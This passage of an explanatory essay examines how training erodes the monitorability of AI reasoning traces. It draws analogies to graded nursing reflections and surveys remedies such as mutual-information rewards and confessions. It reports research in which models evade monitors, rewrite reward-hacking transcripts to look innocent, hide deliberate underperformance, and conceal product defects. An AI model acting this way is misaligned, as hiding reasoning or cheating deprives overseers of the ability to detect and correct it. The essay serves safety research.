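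The effect on the average reward would also be tiny, a fall of 0.001 across all the attempts the grader saw, but training would push hard against the goal statement each time it appeared. Suppose that one attempt in a group of 16 states the goal and gets 0, and that all 16 would otherwise have earned 1. DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt an advantage of −3.87 and each of the other 15 an advantage of +0.26. The pressure would weaken as the model mentioned the goal less often, because the grader would have fewer mentions to penalise.

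OpenAI's deliberate experiments are better evidence, and Redwood Research found them compelling for the properties they tested. But training may change a tone of confidence, which runs through a whole trace, at a very different speed from an admission of a bad goal, which might be a single sentence in one trace out of a thousand. Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions as the target.

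A simpler reason to doubt the scenario is that OpenAI's staff or its automated monitors may well have read enough traces to notice a model stating a goal of gaining power. If a model did so in 0.1% of traces, a search of 5,000 would turn up about five examples. Something milder than an open wish for power might be easier to overlook. OpenAI told the reviewer that it considered the scenario unlikely but could not share its reasons.

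Even if the scenario were true, a monitor might still catch the model trying to do something harmful, because the model would probably have to plan the action in writing. But OpenAI would lose the earlier warning that the model had the goal. The model might also misbehave in subtle ways that need no plan, or pass the goal on to later models that learn from its outputs. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of such goals or other worrying thoughts.

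How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, the report looks very reasonable if OpenAI's unexplained statements are correct, and a bit weaker if judged only on the evidence it published. It is not at all convincing to someone who suspects OpenAI of selecting its evidence. OpenAI answered most of the reviewer's important questions by editing the report before publication, but outsiders still can't check how much training was involved.

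### How much grading it takes

Neither company's figures establish a safe level of exposure. GPT-5.4 Thinking had 1.5% of its attempts graded by a model that received the trace, with no measurable loss of monitorability, while Mythos Preview had at least 5.1% of its episodes exposed and may have suffered a substantial loss. The threshold for harm doesn't necessarily lie between those percentages, because the effect also depends on how the grader uses the trace. A program that ignores the trace could receive it on every attempt and do no harm, while a grader that punishes one kind of admission might eliminate it after grading a small fraction of attempts.

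A more useful measure would include how much the trace changes the reward. Redwood Research suggests comparing the average scores of graders with and without access to the trace, over several versions of their instructions, and dividing the difference by the normal spread of rewards. Averaging over the instructions would remove much of the noise that limited OpenAI's comparison. The reviewer also offers a rough way to turn such a measurement into a dose:

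equivalent attempts = *N* × (spread of reward due to the trace / total spread of reward)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and spread means standard deviation. If the trace accounts for a ten-thousandth of the spread, a billion attempts would change the traces about as much as 100,000 attempts that the grader scored on the trace alone. A simple version of reinforcement learning would predict this, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it, but developers have probably learned more about it than they have published. The formula gives only the total pressure, not whether it falls on many features of the trace or on one.

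Some parts of a trace should be easier to remove than others. Redwood Research expects training against the trace to mainly affect what a model writes unnecessarily, and to have much less effect on its ability to reason without writing. If so, a stray remark about the grader would disappear before the steps of a complicated plan. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview's traces omitted the side task but did not appear to contain a code.

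It also explains why Anthropic could still draw some reassurance from the traces after the error. Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning. It relied on the narrower claim that if a trace doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Accidental grading could remove many optional remarks before that claim became false, but those remarks may be the only place where a developer would learn about a motive.

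Another Anthropic test gives some idea of how much feedback helps a model evade a monitor. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold.

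Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically hard on the monitor, because it doesn't train models against the monitor. An accidental grader also gives much less feedback, only a score. But it may score the model millions of times, and the model doesn't have to be trying to evade anything.

A developer can't tell from an average monitorability score whether this kind of damage has occurred. If 13 tests had equal weight and the score on one fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the average would fall by only 0.03. The developer could find that drop by checking each test separately, but would still miss the damage if no test covered the behaviour that had disappeared from the traces.

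Neither company has published how many penalised attempts it takes to remove a rare admission from a model's reasoning traces, but researchers could measure this directly. They could train a model to pursue a harmless goal, such as recommending a particular brand of tea, and to admit the goal in one trace out of 1,000. They would then penalise the admission in different numbers of attempts and record when it disappeared, while checking that the model still recommended the tea. The result would cover only one rare admission in one model.

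Accidental grading that did no measurable harm to GPT-5.4 Thinking could harm later models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace. A model with more of that control may need less pressure to leave something out.

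## How traces lose information when nobody grades their content

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept every reasoning trace away from graders, their models' traces could have become less informative. Traces also change when developers train a model on its answers alone, train it on text from other models, or build a more capable model that needs to write less down. A developer can fix reward code that leaks traces to a grader, but is unlikely to give up training on answers or making models more capable. A ban on content grading would therefore achieve less if these other causes account for more of the loss.

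### When the grader reads only the output

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, penalties on a model's outputs could also affect its reasoning traces because the same network writes both. A model that learns to avoid certain words in its answers may avoid them in its reasoning too.

Because a trace influences the answer that follows it, grading only the answer can also change the trace. Suppose a coding model always skips a difficult test and ends each task with a message to the user. A grader reads only the message, and gives it 0 if it mentions the skipped test and 1 if it doesn't. The message mentions the skipped test 80% of the time when the trace discusses it and 30% of the time when the trace doesn't, so the average reward is 0.2 for traces that discuss it and 0.7 for traces that don't. Training therefore makes traces that don't discuss the skipped test more common,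 even though the grader never reads them.

Unlike this grader, which punishes an admission, the graders in Yan and Hewitt's experiment only rewarded the wrong behaviour, such as exceeding a word limit. A monitor still caught few violations. Some models wrote answers three times as long as the limit, though their traces were mainly about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor raised the scores by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the task where models learned to favour responses by Gemini, it caught no more cases than the weaker one, because the traces rarely included anything about which model had written a response.

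A model that has just read a word limit is likely to write about it, which might explain this, so Yan and Hewitt repeated the training without mentioning a limit in the prompt. The average monitorability score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. It fell for two of the three models and rose for the third, whose traces listed more of the topics that the answer would cover, which gave the monitor a clue that the answer would be long.

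The researchers also gave the traces to a copy of the model that had never received the flawed reward. On the word-limit task, the copy exceeded the limit about as often with these traces as with others that openly stated that long answers earned a reward. The less open traces listed many topics to cover, and the copy covered them. A trace can therefore cause the behaviour without giving a monitor much warning.

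### When training on answers helps

Grading answers can also make traces more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, for 800 steps. The reward depended only on format and whether the answer was right. They varied the training data and measured monitorability during training, mostly by planting hints and applying OpenAI's monitorability score.

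| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column somewhat overstates the gains from early training because it uses the best score each model reached in the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would produce some gain. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training on science questions made Qwen3-4B much easier to misread on coding questions. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following tasks after training on the other subjects raised the model's peak score from 0.542 to 0.639.

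Following an instruction requires a model to keep checking the prompt, which may explain why this data helped most. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains came with more attention to the prompt and a narrower range of responses, but not with answers that depended more on the trace. A model that refers to its prompt more often will also mention hints in the prompt more often. That would not help a monitor in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, where a reward in past training caused the misbehaviour and the prompt contained no sign of it.

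The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks rose in most runs, but those scores correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with monitorability. The models were also harder to monitor on harder problems. This is consistent with the argument about necessary reasoning, because a hint that gives away the answer is as easy to follow on a hard problem as on an easy one.

These results suggest that the effect of output grading on traces depends on the rewards and tasks. It can improve traces when rewards are accurate and tasks are varied, at least early in training and in small models. But a flawed reward can teach a model to do one thing while writing about another in its trace. A developer with thousands of training tasks probably has some with accurate rewards and some with flawed ones.

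### Habits learned from other models' text

Developers also train models on traces that a model has already written. Deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI published in 2024 to teach models its safety rules, is an early example. In Yan and Hewitt's outline of the method, a model first responds with extra information in its prompt, which in OpenAI's case was the text of the rules. The developer then removes that information and trains the model to produce the same traces and answers without it, so the model learns to reason about rules that are not in its prompt.

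Training of this kind makes the model more likely to write text like the examples, with whatever habits they contain. If the model that wrote the examples had learned to leave some plans out because of a penalty, the examples would contain few such plans for the next model to copy. One accidental grading error could therefore affect later models even if no grader penalised their traces for content. This is an inference from how the training works, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measurement of it.

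The closest experiment is about style. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) started with 15,000 mathematics problems that the open model gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite each trace in the voice of a character, keeping the answer, and then trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten traces. None of the characters was malicious, and none of the examples involved a monitor or anything to hide.

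The researchers then gave the model a main task and a second task, such as a science question and a physics question, and used a monitor to detect the second task in the trace. When the prompt didn't tell the model to hide the second task, the monitorability score was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the retrained one. The researchers had set the monitor to raise a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary runs, so these scores mean that it detected roughly 99% of the second tasks in the original model's traces and 72% in the retrained model's. When the prompt told the retrained model to hide the second task, its score fell to 0.22.

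The retrained model also wrote shorter traces, but it revealed less even in traces of the same length. The drop was smaller when the model needed written reasoning for the second task. On physics questions of that kind, it scored 0.07 below the original model, compared with 0.16 below on questions it could answer without writing. In longer, multi-step tasks, a retrained version of the larger Kimi K2.6 was almost fully monitorable unless the prompt told it to hide something.

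Yong and colleagues built these models to have unusual control over their traces, so the size of the effect does not transfer to ordinary products. They did not identify what causes the effect. The model may have learned from the rewritten examples to treat a trace as a piece of writing in a chosen style, whereas before it had just written out its working. The experiment still shows that training on another model's version of the reasoning can make traces less revealing, even when the training contains nothing about concealment.

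Training on other text can have a similar effect. Haskins and colleagues found more undetected deception after training models on documents about monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) list three ways their test models' traces had become less informative: training on artificially written documents, shortening the traces, and training against a monitor. Developers now write publicly about how they monitor traces, so a model trained on internet text may be exposed to these descriptions long before anyone trains it on a task.

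The nursing student could be in a similar position if her tutor stopped grading the reflection. She may already have learned from the samples in her course handbook that a good reflection contains a mistake, a feeling and a lesson. She may also picture a future employer reading hers. There is some evidence for each influence. The markers in Hong Kong noticed students giving "model answers", and some British dental students altered their portfolios because a mentor would read them. But those markers were discussing assessed work, and none of the student studies compared ungraded reflections by students who had and had not seen samples. The claim that students keep such habits after grading stops is therefore an analogy with the experiments on models, which do not directly support it.

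### How well models can control their traces

Yong and colleagues' retrained model was better at following instructions about the trace itself. Researchers call this ability controllability, and they measure it by asking a model to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or inserting "meow" between all the words. These tests are useful because a model that can't follow a simple rule about its trace would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

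In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported encouraging results. On a set of more than 13,000 such tasks, 13 reasoning models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but all the models scored lower when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the score of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, by more than a factor of ten.

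That decline is compatible with OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. OLMo's training rewarded only correct answers in mathematics, which gives a model no incentive to control its wording. A large developer's training covers many more kinds of task, and some of them might well teach a model to follow instructions in the trace too.

A model that can control its trace need not use that control to hide anything. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's December findings, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute's tests also show only what models can do, since it gave no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use. Yong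 and colleagues' result makes the ability more worrying, because their model revealed less even when nobody had asked it to.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

When a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, that need helps keep the trace informative. This protection shrinks as models improve. In its November study, OpenAI found that a model can do more reasoning without a trace as its base model gets better at predicting text.

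The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If the probability is 1/3, the perplexity is 3. A likely reason for the link with unwritten reasoning is that human writing skips steps. To predict the last line of a textbook solution that leaves out the algebra, a model has to do some of the algebra internally.

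draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. A correlation across models can't show that perplexity alone is responsible, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. But the implication is awkward for developers. Lower perplexity is one of the main things they pay for when they train a larger base model, so this cause of less informative traces comes with the product.

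The AI Security Institute measured unwritten reasoning with mathematics problems, rating each by how long it would take a strong competition student. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes without writing any working. The best earlier model could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates. In September, the institute cautioned that its estimate for Astra at that time might be too high because some test problems could have been in the model's training data.

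The jump is large even compared with recent progress. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can do without a trace has roughly doubled each year. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings:

log₂(40 / 6) ≈ 2.7

If the two studies measure the same thing, Astra gained nearly three years of progress at once. Leaked test problems could account for part of this, and so could the model's design. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through some of the same layers more than once before it writes the next word. Korbak and colleagues based part of their 2025 argument on the fixed number of layers between one written word and the next, and a loop lets the model do more computation between words.

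Forty minutes of student mathematics isn't equivalent to forty minutes of planning a crime, and nobody has established how to convert between them. A long plan involving many files and tools would still be very hard to carry out without notes. But developers can no longer assume with Astra, as they could have in 2025, that a 20-minute problem will leave working in the trace.

The institute had predicted some of this in a May 2026 report on how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. Taylor and colleagues then tracked the relevant properties in pre-release tests of models. Most of those properties, like the two OpenAI studied, concern what a model can do. OpenAI calls its two measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its working.

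### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability directly and found that it had fallen. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace, and better at controlling what the trace contains. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write the trace 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months earlier, no model in OpenAI's tests had exceeded 15.4% overall.

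Astra writes less than Sol, and shorter traces generally reveal less, so brevity could explain some of the fall in monitorability. It can't explain all of it, because monitors that could read everything, including the actions, did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths, according to a passage of the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

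The system card is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The most worrying results also came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitor. In one of them, Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from the monitors. That matters for every other test of the model's capabilities, because developers use those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

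In March, OpenAI restated its commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its leading models. If it kept to that with Astra, and no accident went unnoticed, content grading within Astra's own training caused none of the fall. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both direct pressure on the traces and changes in the architecture. OpenAI's own study is consistent with a jump in intelligence being the cause, but it also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can check Korbak's explanation or the causes he ruled out. A proper test would require training Astra again with one thing changed at a time.

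Content grading still has the largest effect of these causes in experiments. OpenAI's direct penalty cut a monitor's detection of a model's cheating from nearly all cases to almost none, while Yong and colleagues' retraining cut their monitor's detection from about 99% to 72%. But content grading explains little of what happens to released models if developers mostly avoid it. On the present evidence, a developer who never graded a trace would avoid the fastest loss of information, but its traces would still lose some with each more capable model.

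The loss of information also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better than Sol, as several of OpenAI's other tests indicate, but OpenAI can't tell how much better from the flags unless it also knows how many cases the monitor missed in each model.

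## Ways to obtain informative reasoning without rewarding appearances

Ending content grading would not be enough to get informative reasoning in either field. Traces also lose information in other ways, and students may submit very few reflections if tutors stop marking them. Teachers and AI researchers have looked for options between grading content and not grading at all, either by changing what they reward or by finding evidence elsewhere. The teaching proposals mostly lack outcome data. Researchers have tested several of the machine-learning proposals, mainly on small or open models.

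### Credit for writing, whatever the content

Under complete/incomplete marking, a student gets full credit for handing in a reflection and none otherwise. The nursing student would earn the same credit whether she described the late tablet or the safer incident. Unlike a voluntary exercise, the scheme still gives her a reason to write. DeepSeek's formatting reward worked the same way.

None of the student studies compared this kind of marking with ordinary grades. De la Croix and Veen go further and suggest leaving some reflective learning objectives unassessed, but they have no data either. Students marked this way would probably put in less effort, since a hasty page gets the same mark as a careful one. The tutor also has to decide what counts as complete. If she sends a reflection back because it contains too little about feelings, as Sinclair-Penwarden's tutors did, she is grading the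 content again. A minimum word count would avoid this, and an administrator could check it without reading the essay.

Developers do something similar when they hide the trace from the grader. OpenAI gives two reasons to expect a hidden trace to be informative. The model never loses reward for what it writes in the trace, which OpenAI compares to a person's freedom to think privately. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. The second reason is a good argument for expecting the trace to contain reasoning that the model needs, but it doesn't cover remarks that have no effect on the answer.

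The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a policy of hiding traces needs automatic checks. Redwood Research hopes that OpenAI's detection system will prevent a repeat. As a simple check, a developer could add a random string to a sample of traces and search everything the graders receive for it. This would miss a leak in which another model passed on only a summary of the trace.

Hiding the trace gives up any benefit from penalising bad plans, and penalties on the output can still change the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two remedies for the second problem and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. Redwood Research thinks campaigners and company staff would be mistaken to focus too much on keeping traces out of training. Penalties on outputs and training on older models' text may well do more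 damage than a small accidental exposure.

### Evidence from outside the text

A tutor can also ask questions that the student could not have prepared for. De la Croix and Veen's earlier studies of group sessions found that doctors in training develop their own structure for reflecting together, without rules from their teachers. A conversation may therefore not need the kind of template that students learn to imitate. But ten-minute conversations with 120 students take 20 hours, and if the conversations count towards the grade, students will rehearse for them too.

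The drug chart would be better evidence about the late tablet than an essay or a conversation, if staff recorded when they gave each dose. For a model, the equivalents are its actions and internal activity, but both have weaknesses. OpenAI's monitor missed far more cheating when it could not read the trace, and activation probes may fail once the trace stops mentioning the behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that there is currently no promising backup if traces stop being useful. That is slightly too bleak, since OpenAI's internal monitoring system already starts with activation probes, but the results so far don't suggest probes could replace a readable trace.

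Outside evidence is most useful as a check if it is kept out of the reward, as the original tests were in OpenAI's experiment. If a developer adds a new way of catching cheating to the reward, that kind of cheating will probably decrease, but the developer will need another way to detect the rest. Similarly, a tutor who announces that she will mark reflections against the drug charts will probably get accurate accounts of anything the charts record, but no better information about anything else.

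### Comparing a student or a model with its earlier self

De la Croix and Veen also suggest ipsative assessment, which judges how far students have improved on their own earlier work. Students might even set their own learning objectives. The nursing student would not have to match a model answer, so she would have less reason to invent a dilemma or a strong emotion. But she would still be writing for an assessor, and she could exaggerate her progress by handing in a deliberately poor first essay. De la Croix and Veen call the idea ambitious because it needs teachers skilled at coaching and feedback.

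Progress in reflection is also hard to measure. Moniz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between two pieces by the same student. Even if nobody's ability to reflect changed, the differences between students' first and second marks would have a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.23)) ≈ 1.24

times that of the marks themselves. A school would need several early pieces and several late ones from each student to tell progress from chance.

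Comparing a model with its earlier versions is easier, because a developer can save those versions during training and run the same tests on each one many times. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets, the code for its monitorability score and a method for making hint-style tests less sensitive to noise. Other developers can use these to track their own models.

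Developers would need to check whether the model still admits its failures after every training run. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target using four given numbers. The model had already learned to report its failures, but the reward depended only on success. The runs differed only in their random seeds. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten runs ended above the starting model's 68% and ten below it. The average was 63%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen little change.

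Feng and colleagues also restored one run from its halfway point and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling. By the end, the share of failures admitted in the outputs ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten continuations. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, but it means a high admission rate halfway through training does not guarantee one at the end. Admitting failure is only one kind of candour, and these models were small. The instability persisted in larger models, though success rates also varied more.

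With tracking, the developer can see when to go back to an earlier version, but this requires repeated testing, sometimes means discarding training, and doesn't remove any incentive to conceal. Feng and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty made admissions much more consistent between runs. It lowered task performance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models but slightly raised it in a 7-billion-parameter one.

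### A reward for informative traces

Instead of only protecting traces from damage, Bakker and Anwar trained models to write more informative ones. Their reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a coding model cheats in half of its attempts, and its trace states a plan to cheat exactly when it does:

| | Model cheats | Model works honestly |
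|---|---|---|
| Trace states a plan to cheat | 1/2 | 0 |
| Trace states no such plan | 0 | 1/2 |

If *Z* is the kind of trace and *O* is the kind of output, their mutual information is

*I*(*Z*; *O*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *o*) log₂ [*p*(*z*, *o*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*o*))]

Each filled cell contributes ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If all four cells were ¼, the trace would give no information about the cheating and the total would be 0. With 0.4 in each filled cell and 0.1 in each of the others, the total would be about 0.28 bits.

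In training, the model writes *n* attempts at the same prompt *x*, each with a trace *z* and an output *o*. Attempt *i* earns

*r*ᵢ = (1 / length of *o*ᵢ) × [ln π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an output after a particular prompt and trace. Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the part in brackets is ln(0.8 / 0.25) ≈ 1.16. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be 0. A phrase such as "Output code" would therefore earn little, because it could precede almost any program. No monitor reads the trace, and nobody has to specify which misbehaviour to look for.

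Bakker and Anwar added two safeguards. They capped the reward so that the model gains nothing by making its most informative traces even more so, which directs the training towards the least informative. They also limited how much the model could change the outputs that follow a given trace:

maximise *R*(θ), subject to *D*(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

Here *R* is the capped reward, θ stands for the model's parameters, and *D* measures how much the trained model π_θ differs from the original π_ref in what it does after the same prompt and trace. The limit on *D* matters because mutual information doesn't depend on what the trace means. If the model worked honestly whenever it announced a plan to cheat, and cheated whenever it didn't, the mutual information would still be 1 bit. To adopt a private code like this, the model would have to change what it does after a given trace, which the limit penalizes.

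### Repairing three models

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative. They had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to shorten its traces, which lowered a judge's average rating of them on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24% on competition mathematics. A simple reward for longer traces also worked well here.

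The other two models had learned to misbehave without disclosing it. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that, after training against a monitor, wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The other was a copy of gpt-oss-120b trained on artificial documents that first taught it to conceal product defects from customers and then described a monitor that would read its reasoning.

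| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding attempts that passed every test | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other coding attempts that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Responses that denied a product's defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In 1,000 coding attempts, the number of undetected cheats would fall from about 851 to 167, mostly because the model cheats less. The monitor still misses over 60% of the remaining cheating. Longer traces can't explain the improvement, because a model that Bakker and Anwar rewarded for length wrote traces just as long, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

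Rewarding informative traces made the model more honest. Bakker and Anwar explain that a trace can become more informative in two ways. The model can keep cheating and describe it, or it can switch to describing an honest solution and carrying it out. To see which had happened, they gave the original coding model the traces that the retrained one had written. It then passed every test 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% using its own traces. The original model could already turn a good trace into good code, and the training mainly made such traces more common. A model couldn't make this switch on a task that it was unable to solve honestly.

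The method also helped models whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64–68% to 70–75%. The traces became slightly shorter.

A model could raise its reward by copying the answer into the trace, and about a third of the retrained coding model's traces contained a copy of it. Removing the copied text lowered the share of cheating that the monitor caught only slightly, from 37.4% to 35.6%.

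### Does this refute a ban on training on traces?

The mutual-information reward grades the trace's content, and it made traces more informative in these experiments, so rewarding a trace doesn't always damage it. A narrower rule against rewarding a trace for pleasing a reader could still hold, because this reward doesn't depend on a reader's approval. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also used the reward to counteract pressure from a monitor. In one of its tasks, the grader accepted any negative number as a correct answer, and a model trained against a monitor learned to write genuine-looking mathematics before giving one. Adding the mutual-information reward reduced this behavior.

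A developer should still hesitate before making an exception for a leading model. Bakker and Anwar tested models with up to 120 billion parameters and call for further work on whether the gains persist under more training and deliberate attempts at evasion. The method also needs more computation for agents that take many steps.

The reward could miss things that matter to a monitor. The information a trace contains about the output has two parts:

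*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

*X* is the prompt and *Y* is the property the monitor checks for, such as whether the code cheats. The last term covers everything else about the output, including variable names. A model can earn more reward by planning its variable names in detail while revealing nothing more about cheating. If the model cheats on every attempt at a prompt, the trace has no variation in cheating to predict, so the reward does not directly favour an admission.

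Motives are a harder case. If a model would write the same program whether or not it wanted power, the reward would neither penalise a sentence admitting that wish, as an accidental grader might, nor preserve it. The limit on changes is measured from the starting model, so it would also tend to preserve any private code that model already had.

### Confessions that cannot lower the score

A developer can also leave the trace alone and ask for an honest report afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to do this. After the model answers, it receives a prompt to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one and note any uncertainties. A separate grader scores this "confession" only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a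 test keeps its reward for the answer and earns more by admitting the cheating.

This removes the conflict between candour and a high score, but the confession grader can still make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually earn more reward anyway because it is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the coding grader with a hack, so it earns more by hacking. If a false confession would also fool the confession grader half the time, an honest one earns more as long as that grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

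OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same weak model also graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, and eventually the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

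Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just of violations, so if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confess to genuine confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions.

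A confession resembles a student's reflection more than a reasoning trace does, because the model writes it afterward. It may therefore have the weakness that Nisbett and Wilson found in people, who could report what they had done but not always why. In one test, the prompt warned that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without explicitly saying it did so to stay below the limit. When Barak and colleagues tried confessions on OpenAI's monitorability tests, many of which check whether a hint influenced the answer, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the trace. Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. But they worked even when the model had written no trace, so they become more valuable as traces become less informative.

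The argument that honesty is easier depends on the fault being easy to demonstrate. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the grader would notice only 1% of the time. If the model confessed, the grader would misunderstand the explanation and mark it down 10% of the time. Staying silent would then succeed 99% of the time, compared with 90% for confessing. A stronger grader or a larger penalty for omissions could reverse this, but confessions are likely to be least reliable for subtle faults, which developers most need help finding.

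A nursing course could copy the arrangement by grading the student's clinical work and asking for a separate account of her mistakes that cannot lower the grade. It could even give credit for a complete account, so the nursing student would have a reason to mention the tablet. But while OpenAI's training keeps the two exactly separate, the student has to trust a tutor who may also supervise her next placement or write her reference. A tutor who learns of a dangerous error may have to act on it whatever she has promised. The tutor also has less evidence for checking a confession, so credit for admissions might just lead students to report more of the safe faults they already confess to.

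OpenAI's separation could also weaken over time. If the company uses confessions to find and repair flawed tests, the only hacks that still earn rewards will be the ones models don't confess to.

### Reasons to grade the content anyway

Grading the reasoning itself teaches good reasoning more directly than any of these methods. Step-by-step rubrics helped a model solve more mathematics problems soundly, and a penalty on plans to cheat initially increased honest solutions in OpenAI's experiment. Some students say they reflect harder for a mark. A teacher who mainly wants students to practise reflecting, or a developer who mainly wants readable proofs, might reasonably grade the reasoning and accept a less candid record.

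Leaving candour out of the reward has a drawback too, because candour may then vary between training runs. Feng and colleagues also taught their model to write "Thanks for the question." without any rule about when to use it, and after further training the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs. If candour behaves similarly, a developer who wants it consistently may have to train for it explicitly, at least in a separate report.

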